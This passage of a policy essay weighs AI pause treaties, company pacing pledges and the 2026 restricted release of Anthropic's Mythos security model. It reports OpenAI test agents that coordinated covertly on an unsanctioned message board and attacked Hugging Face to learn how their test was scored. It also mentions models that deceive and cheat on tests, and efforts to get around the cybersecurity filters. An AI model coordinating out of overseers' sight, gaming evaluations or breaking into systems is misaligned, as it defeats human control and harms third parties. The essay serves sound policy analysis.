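The number of chips needed to run a model becomes crucial once somebody has trained a dangerous one. Peter Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. To stop people from using a dangerous model, a government would have to monitor even small clusters of chips. The largest open models take up only about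 a terabyte, so a country that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. Barnett therefore classes the training of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, and wants governments to prepare controls before they are sure they need them.

### Secret research and permission to resume

Carlsmith considers algorithms the harder half of the problem, partly because every improvement lets chips that have escaped inspection do more. He calculates that if the leader has halted and methods keep improving at the historical rate, a rogue developer with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half.

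Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement inside a single country, since governments already ban some kinds of research and the threat of prosecution deters most people. Enforcement between rivals is much harder. The United States might be confident that China was building no new data centres, but it could hardly be sure that no secret institute was working on algorithms. Carlsmith compares this with the ban on biological weapons, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years despite that ban. Each side may also start a secret programme because it expects the other to cheat. He thinks surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret programmes everywhere would itself be very frightening.

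He concludes that a large coalition could probably stop anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps for "decently longer", but that these problems may prevent a halt from lasting decades. He adds that the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research. If he is right about both, a treaty that collapsed after a few years could still provide much of its benefit.

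A treaty that contains only prohibitions is comparatively easy to write. Carlsmith thinks a good one should also let safety research continue and approve further development when it is safe enough, but he sees a problem that domestic regulators do not face. The Federal Aviation Administration can examine a manufacturer's secret designs because its staff do not work for a competitor. An international body would have Chinese and American staff, who would need to know how a new American model worked to judge whether it was safe. The United States would assume that the details would reach Beijing at once. Any secret Chinese project could then use them, which would shorten the halt.

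The draft treaty mostly avoids this problem by permitting very little. Developers of medium-sized models may use only listed methods, so inspectors would see few new ideas. Officials can make exceptions for safety tests and for uses such as medicine. The problem returns when the halt ends, because the single monitored project would have to share its methods among rivals. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted verification might help, but he has no firm solution.

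### Plan A, which slows development instead of stopping it

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, published a rival plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group calls this detailed scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries continue to develop AI, but gradually. In the terms used here, this is pacing rather than a halt. Even with the slowdown, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and a mid-2030s America in which only 8% of people have paid work.

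The treaty would hold down both compute and methods, while Plan A lets compute grow and severely limits progress in methods. According to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, this is because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects. Suppose the inspected data centres have 100 times as much compute as a secret project. If their compute grows tenfold, their advantage rises to 1,000 times. If methods instead improve tenfold and leak, the advantage stays at 100 times and the secret project is ten times closer to a dangerous system. Plan A thus gives the official projects a way to stay ahead of cheats, which the treaty lacks.

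One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* would do the reverse, restricting the supply of chips heavily and letting methods improve as fast as the remaining chips allow. This participant thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The choice between the two depends a lot on whether researchers need large amounts of compute to find better methods. If they do, a shortage of chips also slows the improvement of methods.

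Another critic said that Plan A leaves researchers free to publish, so somebody might release a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the planners replied that restricting what researchers can share with each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if there were the political will. Secrecy would also be dangerous because, if only the American and Chinese governments had such a method, each could run it without the other knowing.

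The AI Futures Project includes the draft treaty in its scenario as "Plan S" and thinks it might even be better than Plan A. Lifland, a member of the group, would accept either. If China refused both, he would have the United States resume AI development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. According to one reader, Plan A assumes that its agreement will eventually fall apart and aims to get alignment research as far ahead as possible before then. If so, Plan A accepts the futility argument's first premise, that restraint must eventually fail, and is designed around it.

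### The overhang at the end of a halt

A limit that becomes less effective over time also creates an overhang. Suppose the treaty freezes the largest data centres at their starting size while training methods improve 2.7-fold a year, making them about 1,000 times better after seven years. The legal limit then no longer prevents a dangerous system, and any government that breaks the treaty by using a large data centre can suddenly train a system with the equivalent of about 1,000 times the compute it had at the start.

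This is a large jump, but it would still leave more than four years of delay. Without a halt, the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Better methods bring the total improvement to about 13.5-fold a year, so the world would have passed the same point after roughly 2.7 years. The main harm is that engineers would have to deal with almost three years of progress at once.

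The objection becomes much stronger if chips also pile up. Both plans let companies keep running existing models, so demand for new data centres would continue. If data centres grew fivefold a year throughout the treaty, the jump at the end could cancel the whole delay. The draft therefore lets the United States and China cap yearly chip production. Plan A allows the growth. Because it is a form of pacing, it should build up less of an overhang, but a sudden jump could still follow if the agreement collapsed.

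Limits on research would shrink the overhang as well. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year, seven years of improvement amount to a factor of 17, or about 13 months of ordinary progress. Some critics expect the overhang to grow instead, because companies that cannot buy more chips would put their effort into efficiency. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Cruxes for overhang* argued that some of the tricks these companies found would also work on large clusters and make the eventual jump bigger. The author replied that it is hard to see why companies would pursue such improvements only when they could not expand, since a more efficient method is worth having anyway. That seems right for companies with the staff to do both, though a chip shortage might still shift some effort towards efficiency.

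The worst case is a halt that governments maintain until dangerous models no longer need data centres. Before a graphics card with a fifth of the speed of an H100 could train a system in a year that needs 10^27 FLOP today, training that system would have to take about 160,000 times less computation. Reaching that point would take 12 years at the historical rate of improvement, or 30 years if the computation needed fell 1.5-fold a year, assuming that graphics cards stay the same. Millions of people could then build the system, nobody could inspect them all, and the first to succeed might be someone who had never thought about safety. Anyone with a large data centre could build something far stronger. Without the halt, the first builder would probably have been a big company that governments could find and regulate.

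A halt that ran this long with no alignment progress could easily do more harm than good. But governments need not wait for that point. Under Carlsmith's approach of adjusting the standards along the way, the coalition could take the next step itself while only large data centres could do so. The draft treaty also has officials test medium-sized models to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and it requires a review conference every three years. However, resuming early requires the United States and China to agree that the treaty is failing, and a country with a promising secret project would have a reason to deny it. Without a halt, better methods will also reach consumer hardware eventually, and probably sooner. The halt is worse in this case only if the years without it would have produced well-tested AI systems able to defend against dangerous ones.

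### Where the diplomacy stands

No government has proposed anything close to the draft treaty. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promise to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

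Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always stay in control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use as the compact's subjects, but does not include a limit on training compute.

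Scher and colleagues expected a slow start and outlined a path in stages. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI, and their governments begin tracking chips and researching ways to verify an agreement. In the second, the two countries exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits come only in the third. The Paris Call and the proposed compact resemble parts of the first two stages, but they lack a commitment from the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

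Delaying adoption also makes the draft weaker. If governments adopted it unchanged in November 2027, two years after its publication, training methods would be about seven times more efficient, assuming they improved at the historical rate. A training run at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP could then match one that took 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

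## The 2026 proposals to slow the leading companies and what alignment research gains from time

No government is close to signing the draft treaty, but during 2026 several leaders of AI companies began to ask for a slower pace. Amodei changed his position the most. In January he thought that nobody could slow AI substantially, but in September he asked the whole industry to do so. Whether he was right to change his mind depends on how much safer an extra year of research would make advanced AI. The case for a treaty depends on this just as much.

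### Amodei's change of mind

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His reasons closely match those of Mechanize's founders. He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. If one company declined to build it, he argued, others would build it nearly as fast. Authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no enforcement mechanism that could persuade them to stop.

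Amodei wanted democracies to deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment. This would slow the autocracies for a few years and give democracies a "buffer" they could spend on building AI more carefully. He therefore accepted the first premise of the futility argument but not the second, and did not conclude that restraint was pointless. He asked only for "limited rules" at that stage, but saw a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, depending on evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

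Anthropic shifted its position in June with a report on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* called the report arguably the most important development of a busy month for the company. A passage quoted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) argues that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop development so that society and alignment research could keep up. Some outsiders saw no emergency, including Giansiracusa, who told Scientific American for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that AI writing more of the company's code showed only that the technology was helpful. Around the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on pacing AI development. The letter asked the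 American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His other reason was a July incident at OpenAI.

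While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Amodei stressed that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

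The incident was the kind of evidence Amodei had asked for in January, so his change of mind is fairly consistent. But the obstacles he had listed then remained. Rivals could still overtake a company that slowed down, and nobody had found a way to enforce an agreement with China.

His plan has three steps, and only the last two deal with those obstacles. First, each company gives independent evaluators the same access as its employees so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, the democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible of these agreements,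 and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as among the hardest. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

### Endorsements and suspicion

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already gone further than Altman. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his view that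 no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Other critics thought Amodei was protecting his business. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* had said in June that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, because the money would keep coming in while its competitors stood still.

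Karpf (2026) makes the charge at length in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes that Amodei is sincere but puts commercial ambition first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic and that the company could revise any of them once they got in its way. He is particularly doubtful about the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

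These are good reasons to want the rules in law, but they have little bearing on whether a slower pace would reduce the risk. A leading company benefits from a rule that freezes everyone's position but gains much less from slowing down alone, so the steps Anthropic took by itself are a better test of Amodei's sincerity than his call for regulation.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. By mid-September it had also postponed selling shares to the public until at least 2027 while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

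Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. By then, evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, and the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The essay outlines a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks of each new leading model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and every leading company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without people. The law would also hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies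 should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Amodei still opposed a halt. He called it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever ceased to believe this. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In doing so, he directly contradicted the futility argument's second premise, because a delay cannot reduce a fixed risk.

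Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

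The second step is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's own period could also get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Neither step stops Anthropic from releasing models it has already trained. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

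Release dates may soon be a poor guide to how fast a company is developing AI. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who in August projected from the trend in releases that a new leading model would come out roughly every day by January 2027. He doubted that daily releases would make sense and expected companies to keep most new models private. A company could then release nothing for months while its unreleased models sped up its research.

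Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its own forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's steps. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the group, estimates the effect of a stricter rule that caps capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. The last column below converts each delay into risk, using the earlier invented example in which the risk of catastrophe falls by two percentage points a year.

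| Measure | Estimated delay | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 4 weeks | 0.15 |
| 60 to 90-day wait after every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year | 2 |

The delays given for the two waiting periods are median delays to the date when AI can do nearly all white-collar work. AI would take over AI research before then, and the waiting periods would delay that by only about two weeks and two months, respectively. Lifland says all these figures are very uncertain and the one for the six-week delay is probably slightly too low. That figure is small because researchers keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold. A waiting period has more effect because it applies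 to every new model.

Even so, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days at most, and the real delay would be shorter because the company can keep working with the previous model. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, and says he would stop the car instead.

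### Whether one company should stop alone

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei's refusal to stop alone with a rough calculation. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic's dropping out doubles the risk of it going badly from 20% to 40%.

But this assumes that a company's decision to stop has no effect on the others. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, also quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued in August that each company that stops makes it easier for the next to stop, and that the situation had become so dangerous that nobody at a leading company should be doing capabilities research. If a wider halt would cut the risk to 10%, and Anthropic's withdrawal has a probability q of bringing one about, the risk after withdrawal is 40 − 30q per cent, which is below 20% only if q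 is more than two-thirds. On these figures, Anthropic would need to be fairly confident that others would follow. The September endorsements are some evidence that they might, but Altman and Musk endorsed pacing and did not offer to stop.

### What a year of research could buy

In September Amodei wrote that slowing down could "greatly reduce" the risk if it gave researchers even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he called the models of 2026 an "almost endless gold mine" of information about what can go wrong.

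*The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a comment in which Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, lists what he would do if development slowed. He would improve the methods for seeing what happens inside a model, build stronger controls, and put a lot of effort into getting AI to do alignment research. He also wants detailed investigations of individual incidents, better defences against engineered diseases, and independent auditors with plenty of practice at inspecting AI companies. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, though he says the number changes from day to day.

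Several items on this list take time however clever the researchers are. An auditor learns from one inspection before doing the next, and a country needs time to prepare for an epidemic. This limits how much AI can speed up the work. If a research programme would take people five years and AI can do nine-tenths of it almost instantly, the remaining tenth still takes six months. That tenth might consist of long experiments and checks that people insist on making themselves.

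AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. If it makes capabilities advance ten times as fast as before and alignment five times as fast, each new level of capability arrives with half as much alignment research behind it. A good pacing rule can correct this imbalance as well as give researchers more time. Anthropic's waiting period covers only capabilities research, so its alignment researchers can use a new model immediately. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research, including safety. With a limit of 20%, slightly looser than the 15% cap, it would use 19% and 11%. The ratio would fall from 16 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, so the company would do far more safety research each month than it does now.

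Time also lets people find the faults in one model before they build the next. Hammond points out that companies used to get this time automatically, because people took months to develop each model. He fears that once AI does all the research, three to six months' worth of progress could happen every 24 hours. People can take a long time to notice a fault. OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to the shared message board, and discovered it only after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that takes three months to discover a fault can correct it before the next model if it builds one every six months, but if it builds one every month, three more models may inherit the fault first.

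By this standard, 14 days is too short. METR published its findings on 26 August, more than three weeks after the end of July. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow time for such an investigation, but not for finding something that has gone unnoticed for months.

People can also use extra time to learn how dangerous a system is, even if they don't make it safer. Carlsmith separates "safety progress", the ability to build more capable AI safely, from "risk evaluation", the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be. A year of research that produced no new alignment method could still prevent a catastrophe if it showed that the next model was too dangerous to build and somebody had the power to stop it from being built.

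### Why more time might buy little

Belrose gave the best-known argument against this in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She cited the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as evidence of how alignment research goes without advanced models. Researchers then had little to work with except theory, philosophy and toy systems, and she expected research to stagnate again during a pause.

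Some later research supports her. An old theoretical argument held that training would make AI systems pursue a single goal and seek power to achieve it. Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's researchers had found something much messier, with models picking up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He thinks people who do not build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be wrong. Researchers could hardly have discovered this range of motivations without advanced models.

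But the years since 2023 have also tested the other half of her case. Nobody imposed a pause, and alignment researchers got a steady supply of stronger models, as she wanted. In September 2026 Pachocki still thought no company had solved the problem well enough to keep going at full speed for long. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Three years of access to the newest models were evidently not enough. That doesn't show that a pause would have achieved more, because researchers in 2023 would have had only GPT-4 and weaker models to study.

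If a halt began today, researchers would still have the models of 2026, so they would not be back in the conditions before GPT-3. These models already deceive people, cheat on tests and attack computers, so researchers could study real examples of the behaviour that worries them. Belrose's objection would become stronger as the halt went on, because researchers would have less left to learn from the existing models. Some faults may also appear only in more capable systems.

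If so, several short halts might achieve more than one long one. Suppose studying the current generation of models could remove at most six percentage points of risk, and each year of work removes half of what is left of those six. A three-year halt would remove 3, then 1.5, then 0.75 points, or 5.25 in total. If each of the next two generations offered as much to learn, three one-year halts, one for each generation, would remove 9 points. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is close to Carlsmith's proposal to apply restraint again at each new level of capability. The advantage of several halts also depends on being able to stop again each time, and on neither of the next two generations causing the catastrophe.

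### One or two years, or many

Lifland replied to Amodei on 1 December. He pointed out that Amodei says the right choices could make the risks "very small" and hardly mentions international agreements, which suggests that slowing down within America would be enough. Lifland's group wants a slowdown of many years because it does not believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. It holds this view even after allowing for the companies' use of AI to speed up safety research, plans that Lifland calls "nebulous".

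Both estimates are judgements, and there is no agreed measure of alignment progress to test them against. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. It starts with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the middle of the 15 to 25% range that the commenter on StanislavKrym's post attributes to Amodei. The optimistic case assumes that a year of research halves this risk, and the pessimistic case assumes that halving it takes five years.

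| | Risk halves every year | Risk halves every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 20% | 20% |
| After one year | 10% | 17.4% |
| After two years | 5% | 15.2% |
| Time until the risk is 1% | 4.3 years | 22 years |

The optimist can expect two years to help a great deal, while the pessimist thinks it would take two decades to make the risk really small. But even on the pessimistic view, the first year reduces the risk by 2.6 percentage points, more than the 0.1 to 1 point a year that Carlsmith considers enough to justify a delay. Someone who agrees with Lifland about how hard the problem is should therefore want the extra year, even though they should also think it is far too little. The futility argument works only if extra time barely reduces the risk, which neither Amodei nor Lifland believes.

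In November Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September he had asked for one or two extra years, which is longer than that lead, so America cannot get them just by using it up. It would have to persuade China to slow down too, or lengthen the lead, which is why he wants to keep chips from China. His plan therefore also depends on what happens in China, which puts him closer to Lifland than he appears.

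The lead might shrink more slowly than these figures suggest. Lifland and colleagues point out that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and fewer good methods to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, which slowing down would leave intact.

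### When to slow down

A year gained can be worth much more at one time than at another. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is an argument for halting later, since researchers learn more from better models. Better models can also do more of the alignment research, so each month of a later halt could produce more of it. Governments may also not act until they are frightened. Leicht expects them to try pacing soon, perhaps after further incidents.

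In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic is taking this reasoning to its limit. CA23 thinks the company plans to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then stop and use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Even if research went ten times as fast during the halt as it does now, the halt would produce less than ten months' worth of research at today's pace. A company that waits for the best time to use its lead may have almost none left by then.

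A late halt also leaves little room for mistakes. Westover compares rules that stop a company only when its next model looks dangerous to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. The room for mistakes shrinks as research speeds up. If a government takes a week to recognize the danger, companies make a week's progress at today's pace. If Hammond is right about fully automated research, they could make as much progress in that week as they used to make in two to three and a half years.

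Westover adds that a company can create danger before it builds a dangerous model, because thieves can steal its research methods. Slowing down early avoids some of this danger, but a halt that began too early would use up political support while researchers had only weaker models to study and less help from AI.

Pacing rules differ in when they slow progress. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on compute for capabilities research with a rule that companies must use older models for that research. A cap slows progress immediately. Requiring older models does little at first, because people still do much of the research, but it has more effect later, when the newest models would otherwise be building their successors. The post recommends using both if politics allows, which would give researchers some extra time now and more time later,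 when a month of unrestricted progress would be far more dangerous.

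## Withholding powerful models in 2026 while defenders prepare

A company can also restrain itself by withholding a finished model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because of similar abilities. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to repair it before attackers had an equally good tool. Neither company expected such abilities to stay rare, so these cases are a useful test of whether restraint changes anything when it is bound to fail eventually.

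### Why a head start can help

A new AI ability usually appears first in one or two expensive models and becomes common later. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the time in between an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that keeping dangerous abilities from ever spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls, and that governments should instead use the buffer to prepare society.

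A buffer helps only if defenders can use the model's abilities while attackers cannot. Releasing a dangerous model to everybody on the first day lets attackers start at the same time as defenders, while locking it away prevents defenders from using it to make repairs during the buffer. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described this as giving them "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

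Bostrom had already argued in 2002 that the order of inventions matters. In his paper *Existential Risks*, he introduced "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he accepted something close to the futility argument's first premise, conjecturing that people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, as long as research continues. But he rejected the second premise, arguing that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context.

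Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more weight on building defenses than on slowing AI down. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called for defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others. His examples include more secure software and cleaner indoor air to limit the spread of disease. Withholding a model while defenders use it combines slowing down with building defenses, because it delays attackers' access to the model and speeds up repairs.

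### Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to secure their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public.

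The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that 99% of the flaws were still open. Willison (2026) agreed with the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

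Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. It gives no total for how many of these the partners had fixed, but it does give examples, such as 271 flaws that Mozilla found and fixed in one version of Firefox.

In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. These were still a small share of those who needed help. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

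General release came on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release. The public version, Claude Fable 5, used the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but filters passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so the public got most of the model's abilities while its hacking skills stayed restricted. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the filters without finding one. However, Anthropic acknowledged that a British government team had made progress towards one in a short test, and that probably nobody can rule out such methods completely. The filters are therefore another form of restraint that may eventually fail.

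On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. It understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's filters, but said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. While the order was in force, it kept Mythos 5 from defenders as well as attackers, which partly wasted that period of the buffer. Anthropic later restored both models.

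Anthropic widened access again on 21 August by letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. They received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but could not give the model other instructions. On 6 October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

### How soon others caught up

The first rival took about three weeks to come close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had managed 3 of 10, and no model before Mythos had succeeded. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the simulated network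 had no active defences, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

Mythos Preview soon pulled ahead of GPT-5.5. When AISI tested a newer version, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and finished a second simulation that no other model had completed. By the summer, The Decoder reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Mythos 5 in one of the institute's tests.

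Defenders can keep their head start after a rival builds an equally capable model if the rival restricts its model too. The danger grows much more when an open-weight model reaches the same level, since anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI judged that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. If the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This is only a projection from the July tests, and the actual date could be earlier or later. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models at that level within 6 to 12 months.

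The buffer for the most dangerous use was therefore probably longer than the three weeks OpenAI took to catch up, but it was still only months. It began before the announcement, because Anthropic had been searching open-source software with an early version of the model since February.

### OpenAI's four weeks with Astra

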